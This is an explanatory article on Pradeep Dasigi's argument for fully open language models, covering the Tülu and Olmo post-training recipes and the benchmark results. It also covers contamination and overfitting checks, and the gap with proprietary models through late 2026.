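# Pradeep Dasigi's case for fully open language models and open post-training

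## What Dasigi has argued in public and what "fully open" means

Pradeep Dasigi is a computer scientist who works on turning raw language models, the programs behind chatbots, into something people can use. He did most of this work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, where he helped develop Tülu, a series of published training methods, and Olmo, a family of language models. Most companies in the field keep their training methods private, whether they sell access to their models or give the finished models away. Dasigi argues that developers should also publish the data, the code, the order of the training steps and the partly trained versions of the model. Much of what people mean by a model's safety comes from the last phase of training, when it learns, among other things, to refuse some requests. Outsiders can seldom see how a company carried out that phase.

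### How developers make a language model

Training begins with pre-training. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text and have it predict the next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that later predictions are slightly better. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out roughly when a model developed a skill or an unwanted behavior.

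A pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a senior colleague of Dasigi's at Ai2, described it in The Letter Two's *Ai2 Releases Tulu 3 to Unlock the Open-Source Post-Training Black Box* (2024) as "not able to follow human instructions, is not safe nor robust". Post-training, which Dasigi also calls adaptation, is meant to fix these problems. Developers first give the model example prompts with answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They may then show it pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference tuning), and finish by rewarding it whenever a program confirms that its answer is correct, a method Ai2 named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

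A recipe is a full account of such a process, detailed enough for somebody else to repeat the training. It covers the data, their proportions and order, the algorithms and settings, and the tests used to judge the result.

### What an outsider receives

A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stays on its owner's computers, and customers send it prompts and get answers back. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, but the developer holds back some or all of the training data or the recipe. The developer of a fully open model releases the weights, all the training data and the full recipe.

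| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | None or part | Yes |
| Training code and recipe | No | None or part | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Rarely | Yes |
| What an outsider can do | Send prompts and read the answers | Also run the model privately, look inside it and train it further | Also repeat the training, change one step of it, or search the data for the source of a behavior |
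| Examples | Claude, GPT | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek | Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia |

Nathan Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 paper and Dasigi's colleague until 2026, draws nearly the same lines. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) defined open source as "weights plus training data and code". He also warned that openness is a matter of degree, citing Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it. Licenses complicate the distinction further because some developers of open-weight models attach conditions to the download, such as a separate agreement for companies above a certain revenue.

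Lambert's definition leaves out intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 includes them because, as it explained in a post of 30 November 2026, researchers who want to know how a model developed often have only its final weights. With that post, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training. A researcher can resume training from one of those checkpoints with a different recipe.

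Full release is uncommon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. There are exceptions besides Ai2. In the report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

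### Dasigi's work from Tülu to Olmo 3

Dasigi's entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Pradeep Dasigi*, goes back to 2009 and includes his Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis on language understanding. Before chatbots dominated the field, he spent much of his time building tests. He was first author of Quoref (2019), a set of reading questions that a system can answer only by working out which words refer to the same thing, and of a 2021 collection of questions about research papers. That background shows in his later work, where he repeatedly examines whether a high score means what it seems to mean.

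Dasigi, third of eleven authors, and his colleagues made the first Tülu, released in June 2023, by fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on openly available data. Tülu 2 followed in November 2023. It was built on Llama 2 and added direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without first training a separate model to score them. Lambert recalls in *Farewell Ai2*, an essay about leaving the institute written for his newsletter Interconnects, that this was the first public success with DPO at that size.

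Ai2 was meanwhile training its own model from scratch, and released the first OLMo (later spelled Olmo) in February 2024. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 both came out in November 2024. On 30 January 2025, Ai2 announced in *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek V3* (2025) that it had applied the Tülu 3 recipe to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. Ai2's *Latest research* lists DR Tulu, a recipe for agents that search through documents and write long answers, on 18 November 2025, and Olmo 3 two days later. With *Olmo 3*, Ai2 released what it calls the "entire model flow", meaning every stage of the model's development, along with a way to trace results back to the training data. Dasigi is an author of the papers on all of these models, but the long, partly alphabetical author lists of the later Olmo papers give little idea of how much he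 contributed.

Tülu 3 is less open than Olmo because it is built on Llama, whose pre-training data Meta never released. Outsiders can repeat every step of Tülu 3's post-training, but they cannot check what Llama had learned before Ai2 began working on it. Lambert lists Tülu 3 among fully open models, which is fair for the part Ai2 built but too generous for the model as a whole. Olmo was the first model Dasigi and his colleagues had that was open from the start of pre-training.

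No public source shows where Dasigi was working at the end of 2026. An undated biography, Underline's *Pradeep Dasigi*, describes him as a senior research scientist at Ai2 with interests in "efficient data curation, robust learning algorithms, and fair evaluation". A third-party directory page, *Pradeep Dasigi*, still listed him at the institute when its editors last reviewed it on 12 March 2026. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has an undated profile, *Pradeep Dasigi*, that lists him as a member of Ai2's groups.

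### What he has said under his own name

Ai2 published much of the argument for these models under its name alone. On its Tülu 3 page, Ai2 calls the fine-tuning data "the most important piece of the puzzle" and often the least transparent.

Dasigi's own case rests mainly on a talk he gave on 14 February 2025, *Open General-purpose Language Model Adaptation* (Dasigi, 2025). He headed two of his 41 slides "We need fully open adaptation procedures". This demand concerns only post-training, so Tülu 3 meets it even though Llama's pre-training data remain secret. The slides consist of headings and bullet points, so readers have to piece together his reasons from the points under each heading.

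Dasigi took some of the slides from Lambert's tutorial on post-training. He thanked Lambert at the start and marked the borrowed slides with the tutorial's name. They include the definition of adaptation, the outline of the training stages and most of the mathematics. On one of them, Lambert states that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that first trains a scoring model and then tunes the language model against it, consistently beats DPO, normally by about one percent. On the next slide, which carries no credit, Dasigi gave the results of a trial for Tülu 3, in which a variant of DPO that corrects for the length of answers scored 57.3 and the best PPO run scored 55.5. Attributing the whole deck to Dasigi would therefore credit him with a rule that his own team's choice of method went against.

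Three claims come through clearly enough to count as his.

**Published recipes narrow the gap with proprietary models.** After two slides calling for openness, Dasigi presented results under the titles "Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1 is one of the best general models" and "Recipe works at 405B too". The implied argument is that if a recipe anyone can read produces a model this good, other people can start from it and secrecy is worth less than it seems. Ai2 had made the explicit comparison with a closed rival two weeks before the talk, when it described the 405-billion-parameter version as competitive with or better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Dasigi disclosed that his team had used GPT-4o to write new prompts to fill gaps in its training data, so the open recipe relied partly on a closed model.

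**Full release makes results checkable.** Much of the talk is about how developers can fool themselves. When they tune a model against a set of tests, the scores rise whether or not the model has improved at anything else. The Tülu team therefore kept a second set of tests that it ran only at the end. It also removed training data that overlapped with the tests, a step called decontamination. It counted a test question as overlapping with a training example if at least half of the question's tokens (words or fragments of words) were in eight-token strings that also appeared in the example. Dasigi wrote, "Many public datasets have high overlaps with popular benchmarks!"

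He then applied the method to his own model, Tülu 3. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a demand for a fixed number of marked sections. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 scored 83.2 on it, but only 27.8 on new instructions of a similar kind, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The scores of Llama and another rival fell about as much, and Dasigi concluded that much of the field's progress on IFEval might be overfitting, that is, learning the test instead of the skill. This is good evidence that he takes checking seriously, but weaker evidence for openness, because the developers were checking their own model. The case for full release also depends on outsiders being able to run such checks without relying on the developer's candor, a point that isn't stated in the slides.

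**Building large systems in the open turns up research problems.** The last two slides before the questions are titled "Scientific value of large projects". Dasigi listed what the team had learned, for example that safety training hardly interacts with training in other skills, and two techniques it had tried and dropped. Outsiders rarely learn of such failures when a company builds a model. He ended with open questions, among them how well training generalizes and how to use reinforcement learning where no program can verify the answer. Both questions seem to have led to published work within the year. In July 2025 he co-authored *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, and that November DR Tulu trained an agent with grading rubrics instead of a single correct answer. A closed laboratory would presumably have run into the same problems by building at the same scale, but publication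 lets people elsewhere work on them too.

The slides contain no argument about misuse of released models, and Dasigi's public record on openness is thin. No known signed essay or interview by him makes the case at length. *Building an open source LM, with Iz Beltagy and Dirk Groeneveld* (2023), an episode of Ai2's podcast NLP Highlights, covers what it means to open-source a language model, but its page names the two guests and no host, so it does not show whether Dasigi took part. The fuller argument comes from the papers he wrote with others, Ai2's announcements, and Lambert, who also has reasons of his own. For example, Lambert wants open models partly to keep power over AI from concentrating in a few hands, and no evidence links Dasigi to that view.

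### Ai2 in 2026

Many of the people who built these models with Dasigi have since left. Ai2 announced on 12 March 2026 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that he was joining Microsoft along with Hajishirzi, the last author on all three main Tülu papers, and two others. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* later raised the count to at least ten, including the core of the Olmo group. Dasigi is not among those named. Ai2 called it "a small number of departures" and said that its mission had not changed.

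Funding was one factor. Ai2's board chairman, Bill Hilf, said that research on open models at extreme scale was very hard to do inside a nonprofit. Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation for which Allen left instructions. GeekWire's unnamed sources said the fund is replacing Ai2's annual budget with grants for particular proposals, and will probably favor practical applications over open foundation models. The fund's spokesperson said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the wider strategy was still being developed.

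Ai2 also has support from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which are backing a $152 million project to build open models for science. Noah Smith, another of Dasigi's regular co-authors, leads the project. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a tool* (Bishop, 2026) reported a grant that fits Ai2's turn toward applied work, though Ai2 plans to release the training code there too. Ai2 also still uses the Tülu name. On 1 December 2026, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced the release of a research agent with 4 billion weights, along with its training environments, so that others can reproduce the training.

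Lambert, who also left in 2026, was more pessimistic about the wider competition. He wrote in Interconnects that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been & falling further behind".

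## Publishing the recipe to narrow the gap with proprietary models

Two years before that verdict, Lambert, Dasigi and their colleagues set out to close the gap. In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), they complained that companies disclosed little about their post-training. As of 20 November 2024, nobody had released the post-training data for any of the top fifty models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on which of two answers is better. Open alternatives such as Tülu 2 and Hugging Face's Zephyr used simpler, cheaper methods and had fallen behind in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

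A university group that wanted to post-train a model therefore had to use dated methods or guess at what the companies were doing. The Tülu 3 team reasoned that a complete recipe, including the ideas that failed, would let others start from the best methods known.

### From a list of skills to a finished model

The team began by listing the skills it wanted the model to have: recalling facts, reasoning, mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, general chat and safety. It chose tests for each skill and used the scores to make later decisions about data and settings. It held back some other tests until the end.

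Next, the researchers gathered prompts from public datasets, dropping any dataset without a clear license. They excluded ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who posted the conversations hadn't agreed to their use in training. Where public data ran short, the researchers had GPT-4o write new prompts. A model that writes thousands of math problems tends to repeat itself, so they gave GPT-4o different personas, such as a machine-learning researcher, from a collection of about 250,000 and asked for a problem to suit each. This yielded about 220,000 math problems and 35,000 programming exercises.

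Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also needs an answer to every prompt. The team generally kept answers written by a person or a leading model and used GPT-4o to replace weaker ones. To choose the proportions of the mixture, the researchers trained specialist models on the data that most improved a single skill, which gave them a rough upper limit for that skill. They then blended the data and adjusted the blend to bring one general model closer to those limits. With the final mixture of about 939,000 prompts, the 8-billion-weight Llama averaged 60.1 across the tests, compared with 48.3 for the Tülu 2 mixture. When the team retrained without the math data, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1, while scores for most other skills barely changed.

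Preference tuning came next. For each prompt, four models generated answers, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average was labeled as chosen, and a random lower-rated answer was labeled as rejected. Some pairs included an answer from the SFT model, which Dasigi explained teaches a model about the kinds of mistakes it actually makes.

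The team trained on these pairs with a length-normalized version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c)-s(y_r)]\big)\right],\qquad s(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{|y|}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, so $s(y)$ measures how much the answer's log-probability has risen per token since this stage began. $\beta$ is fixed, at 5 in the final runs, and a higher value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into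 one between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so $s$ is zero for both answers and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by an average of 0.1 per token and lowers that of the rejected answer by the same amount. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 5 × [0.1 − (−0.1)] = 1, and $\sigma$ gives about 0.73. Training keeps raising this number. Plain DPO uses the same formula without dividing by length. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so in plain DPO a long answer can build up a large difference from many tiny changes. Dividing by length also helps counter the common tendency of human and model judges to favor longer answers.

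In the early trial that Dasigi showed in his talk, this method beat PPO and the other alternatives:

| Method | Best average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model before preference tuning | 55.7 |
| SimPO (a variant with no frozen reference model) | 52.9 |
| Plain DPO | 55.2 |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 57.3 |

Every run started from the same early version of Tülu 3 and used UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with rated answers. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model. But the team had tried six settings for that method, two each for PPO and SimPO, and one for plain DPO. The six length-normalized runs ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, a much wider spread than that between the methods, so the others might have matched it with more tuning. In a later trial, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO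 took about 4 hours on one. Lambert and colleagues chose DPO largely because it needed less compute, and acknowledged that more tuning could improve PPO.

The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers, a program marks them, and PPO adjusts the weights to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\left[v(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right]\right],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

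Here $y$ is an answer the model has just written to prompt $x$, and $v$ is the reward. The team set $\alpha$ to 10 after pilot runs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is now a copy of the model from just before RLVR. $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes that movement, and was 0.05 for the final 8-billion-weight model.

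Suppose a model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 50. The correct answer is 72 − 50 = 22. If the model's working ends in 22, the program extracts that number, matches it with the stored answer and gives a reward of 10. If the model multiplies correctly but then writes 32, it gets 0. With a divergence of 2, the penalty is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which leaves 9.9 for the correct answer and −0.1 for the wrong one. PPO compares these results with a prediction from a second model. If the prediction was 6, the correct answer did about 4 better than expected and becomes more likely, while the wrong one did about 6 worse and becomes less likely. Because the program checks only the final number, a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

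The team used about 30,000 prompts for the RLVR stage, half of them math problems and half instructions that a program can check. RLVR raised the 8-billion-weight model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6. The 70-billion-weight model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5 and its overall average at 76.2. SFT and DPO produced nearly all of Tülu 3's gains, though RLVR is the part that became famous.

### How the results compared with Meta's and DeepSeek's

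Tülu 3 and Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 start from the same pre-trained weights, so any difference between them comes from post-training. They are therefore the fairest comparison of an open recipe with a partly secret one. In the versions with 70 billion weights, Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 over twelve tests and Meta's model averaged 74.1.

Tülu 3's whole lead comes from two tests. It scored 88.3 on safety against 76.5 for Meta's version, and 49.8 against 33.4 on AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two chat answers. Meta's version averaged slightly higher on the other ten tests, 78.0 to 77.7. The AlpacaEval score may also be inflated, because the judge is a GPT-4 model and Tülu 3 had trained on answers that GPT-4o preferred. Still, a nonprofit had roughly matched one of the world's richest companies using a public recipe, which is good evidence for Dasigi's claim as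 of late 2024.

Tülu 3 compares less well with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 than the averages suggest. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen averaged only 72.8 because it scored 34.2 on a reading test called DROP. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores to models that failed to follow the required answer format or repeated themselves. Without DROP, Tülu 3 and Qwen are level. Among the smaller models, Qwen led 66.5 to 65.1.

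In January 2025 the team applied the recipe to the 405-billion-weight Llama:

| Test | Tülu 3 405B | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests, without safety | 80.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 67.3 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 55.5 | 52.9 | 44.9 | 53.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 51.4 | 38.5 | 53.5 | 65.0 |
| Safety | 86.7 | 86.8 | 72.2 | 90.9 |

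Tülu 3's lead over DeepSeek V3 comes entirely from PopQA. Meta's version also beat DeepSeek easily on that test, so the advantage probably comes from Meta's pre-training of Llama. Tülu 3 and DeepSeek were level on the other eight tests.

RLVR helped more at this size than it had with the smaller models, raising the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that the team used 256 graphics processors (GPUs) and had intended to train for longer, but ran out of computing power while the model still seemed to be improving. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had released R1, whose recipe centered on reinforcement learning at a much larger scale, so the recipe Ai2 had just matched was already going out of date.

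### Ai2's own models and the data behind them

Tülu 3 left open whether the recipe would work on a model that Ai2 had trained from scratch. The team then used it on OLMo 2, which showed that the method was not tied to Llama. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation with a colleague on his last day at Ai2, Lambert was asked how the team got from Tülu 3 to OLMo 2 and replied, "We just applied the recipe."

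A year later, Olmo 3 added models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Lambert describes it as a reasoning update to the Tülu 3 recipe, with the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The team changed how it made preference pairs, using answers from larger and smaller models of the same family instead of a judge's ratings. The team could have rebuilt DeepSeek's R1 recipe but chose to fit reasoning into its existing recipe. Lambert thinks this was easier but left less room for improvement. He blames the limits of Ai2's organization, since a more complicated recipe needs more teams working in parallel. Timbers was less critical and thought the time it took to follow R1 was reasonable. Ai2 announced an update, Olmo 3.1, in December 2025.

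Tülu 3's use of other companies' models is a more serious problem for the claim that open methods suffice. GPT-4o was easy to replace as a judge. When the team compared judges on the same 10,000 prompts, models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3 and models trained on the largest Llama's ratings averaged 57.2. The team picked GPT-4o because it was cheaper and more convenient. The persona-based training data, most of which GPT-4o wrote, was harder to do without. Removing it from the SFT mixture lowered the 8-billion-weight model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 72.8 to 53.6, although the overall average fell by only 1.5 points.

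The choice of starting model mattered even more for mathematics. After SFT on the same data, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion scored 49.4. This gap of about 18 points is larger than the 12 points Llama gained from all of Tülu 3's later training.

Olmo 3 doesn't have this problem, because Ai2 published its pre-training data. But according to Lambert, its SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek, whose developers withhold their own training data. The recipe is open, since an outsider can download the answers those models generated and repeat Ai2's training, but in its present form it depends on strong models that companies with far more money trained first. The results therefore support the claim that an open recipe can bring a small team close to existing models, which is narrower than what Dasigi's slides imply. Nothing in the record shows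 a small team taking the lead without those models.

### The gap in late 2026

Most measurements of the gap concern open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight release and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, so the gap shows no clear sign of closing. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

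The gap looks worse when measured in points. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, reported in October that the open-weight gap on its main index had widened from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The firm had just revised the index, and 60 percent of it now relies on private test sets or withheld answers. The gap may have widened because open-weight developers had tuned their models to the old public tests, or because the new tests are better at separating strong models.

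We can't learn much about fully open models from either comparison. Mozilla, which puts the delay at about four months, also uses "open" to mean downloadable weights. The newest fully open model in Lambert's October 2026 list of key models for research was Olmo 3, which was then eleven months old. Over the same period, his timeline of open-weight models gained GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The gap for fully open models is almost certainly much wider than three months.

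The companies within a few months of the frontier thus stay there without releasing their data. This counts against Dasigi's claim, but many of them publish their methods, and Lambert finds Chinese laboratories especially willing to share small technical details. DeepSeek, a well-funded laboratory, apparently didn't need Ai2's guidance. It arrived at a recipe very similar to Tülu 3's at about the same time, and had the computing power to do more with it.

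In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University on 20 November, Lambert (2026) argued that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements", and compared it with pre-training in early 2023. He showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training had grown from 5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 percent by the end of 2026, while pre-training had shrunk from 67 percent to 7 percent.

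Much of the cost comes from the training tasks. The final training runs for the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 took fewer than 900 GPU-hours in total, not counting the experiments that led up to them. Models are now trained on tasks that take much longer than a word problem. In one Microsoft training run that Lambert cited, the median attempt at a math or science problem lasted 7 minutes, and the median attempt at a software-engineering task lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. Companies also pay for other models to grade answers that no simple program can check. Lambert thinks the problem can be solved with enough funding and commitment. He has an interest in saying so, since he now runs Trillium Labs, which he describes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) as his new post-training nonprofit.

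The recipes have also changed. Several leading developers now train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and web search, then merge them into one general model. The general model writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist supplies a target for every token. Xiaomi introduced the method, and DeepSeek and Nvidia have since used it with more than ten specialists. Lambert told Timbers that Tülu 3's three stages had been close to what the companies were doing, but that Olmo 3's no longer were. He still thinks DPO is useful for teams getting a first recipe to work on a limited budget.

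Most outsiders could not afford to train the specialist models, even with a perfect description of the new method. Nvidia found that merging works badly when the specialists and the general model have learned from different data. Lambert wants the company to release some of its specialists, along with the general model from before the merge, so that researchers could study this problem without first paying to train a dozen models.

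## What outsiders can check and study after a full release

A training recipe that has fallen behind those of the best companies can still be useful to researchers if it is fully released. They can repeat a training run, check a reported score, or change one part of the training to see its effect. Each of these tasks requires different files.

To repeat a training run, a researcher needs its starting weights, data, code and settings, and enough computing power. Lambert and colleagues released the data, code and settings for Tülu 3's post-training, and Meta distributes the Llama weights it started from. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, reran the preference-tuning stage of both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 and used the resulting models as baselines in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026).

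To check a score, a researcher needs only the final weights, the test questions and the exact evaluation code. The code matters because a model can lose points just by putting its answer in the wrong format. This check is possible with any open-weight model, but it only confirms that the model gives those answers. To find out whether the questions appeared in the training data, the researcher has to search that data.

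A researcher who wants to change one part of the training also needs a checkpoint from just before that part. The Tülu 3 team published its two smaller models after every stage, so an outsider can start from the SFT model and swap only the preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes this kind of experiment on the 7-billion-weight SFT version of OLMo 2. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the model scored 48.6 before preference tuning. It scored 56.0 after tuning on Tülu's preference pairs, 50.2 on the public HelpSteer set and 58.2 on a new mixture. The runs started from the same model, so the choice of pairs probably accounts for most of the difference.

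### How the Tülu 3 team guarded its scores

The Tülu 3 team held back tests until the end for every skill on its list except safety. In mathematics, for example, the team used GSM8K and MATH to guide its work and DeepMind Mathematics to check it. Dasigi reported that the gains from each stage generally carried over to the unseen tests.

Holding tests back doesn't help if the questions are already in the training data. Dasigi warned that overlaps were especially common in datasets of real chatbot conversations, presumably because people paste test questions into chatbots. Searching for exact copies of a whole prompt was too strict, since it would miss a copy with one changed word. The team also considered comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but these made it hard to tell a copied question from another question on the same subject. As a middle ground, the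 team chose the rule about shared eight-token sequences.

Suppose a test question reads, "A farmer packs 9 crates with 14 melons each and then gives away 30 melons. How many melons are left?" If each word or number is one token, the question has 20 tokens. A training example begins, "A farmer packs 9 crates with 14 melons each and then sells 12 of them." The two share their first 11 tokens. That run contains four overlapping eight-token sequences, which together cover 11 tokens, or 55 percent of the question. The rule requires at least half, so the example is a match. If the training example instead begins, "A grower fills 9 boxes with 14 melons apiece," the longest shared run is three tokens and the overlap is zero, even if the rest of the problem requires the same calculation.

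Dasigi's evidence of overfitting in instruction following came from one of the unseen tests, IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution"):

| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.0 | 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 83.2 | 27.8 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 76.0 | 24.6 |

The drops on the new constraints don't prove overfitting, because those constraints may be harder. The evidence that Tülu 3 overfit is stronger because its recipe is public. Dasigi disclosed that its reinforcement learning used "synthetic IFEval-like data", and anyone can download those prompts. Nobody outside Meta can check Llama's post-training data for similar prompts.

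Dasigi and others followed this up in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a harder public test called IFBench. IFBench has 58 types of constraint, compared with 25 in IFEval, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which used both. Dasigi and his co-authors concluded that most models overfit to a small set of constraints, and that IFBench remained difficult even after training aimed at following constraints. They acknowledged covering only instructions that a program can check, some of which seem contrived. Outsiders can also run IFBench on closed models, so this kind of check depends more on having a good test than on full release.

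Dasigi listed two techniques that the team tried and dropped. One was rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and developers train it on only the best ones. The other was process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the result. Reports of such failures can save other groups time, but they show only that a method did not work well enough to be included in one recipe. Anyone who suspects the team gave up too early can use its data and code to try again.

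### Paraphrased test questions in Olmo 3's data

Matching sequences of tokens misses paraphrases like the one about the grower. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how many such duplicates remained in Olmo 3's training data. The team, most of whom work at Arb Research, embedded all the post-training data and a random 1 percent of the pre-training data, then looked for the training items closest to each test question. To get around the difficulty that had led the Tülu team to avoid embeddings, they had a language model judge whether each close pair posed the same problem. They checked its judgments against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates but missed many partial duplicates, so the true numbers are probably higher.

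Researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Olmo 3's own decontamination method would have removed 5.8 percent of the duplicate pairs for Codeforces and 0.1 percent for MBPP. The method OpenAI described for GPT-4 removed 6.5 percent of the Codeforces pairs, and the one Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8 percent. The researchers also found that the reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word copies of about half the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Ai2 has since fixed that error.

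The figure for MBPP sounds worse than it is. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and almost any large collection of code will include one. The test is arguably meant to measure whether a model has learned to write such functions. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten MBPP problems, its score on a separate coding test, HumanEval, rose from 55.3 to 67.0, which suggests it had learned something useful.

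Their experiment with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, is better evidence that duplicates inflate scores. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so they could add a known amount. They wrote four variations on each of 125 questions and put them into a set of 10,000 training examples. They then tested Olmo 3 on the other half of MuSR, whose questions they had not duplicated. After ten passes through the data, it scored 11.4 points higher than a model trained without the variations. There was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the comparison model got worse. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points, and for them the effect was already clear after five passes. They based the amount on how often duplicates of MBPP occur, which is high for a test that had none.

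Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated. They could find the duplicates only because Ai2 had published the data, and penalizing Ai2 for those duplicates would create "a perverse incentive against transparency".

### Tracing behavior back to the training data

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to predict what preference tuning would do to a model before anyone ran it. They used Dolci, Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They first trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on Dolci's SFT data. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the Llama model's internal activity into about 65,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as an apology or a discussion of scripture.

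The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters. Separately, they sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by the subject matter of the answers, ignoring which answer was the chosen one. For each pair and each feature cluster they calculated

$$u=\frac{n_{\text{chosen}}-n_{\text{rejected}}}{n_{\text{cluster}}},\qquad \Delta=\bar u_{\text{inside}}-\bar u_{\text{outside}}$$

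$n_{\text{chosen}}$ is the number of the cluster's features that appear only in the chosen answer, $n_{\text{rejected}}$ is the number that appear only in the rejected answer, and $n_{\text{cluster}}$ is the size of the cluster. $\Delta$ is the average of $u$ within one group of pairs minus its average across all other pairs.

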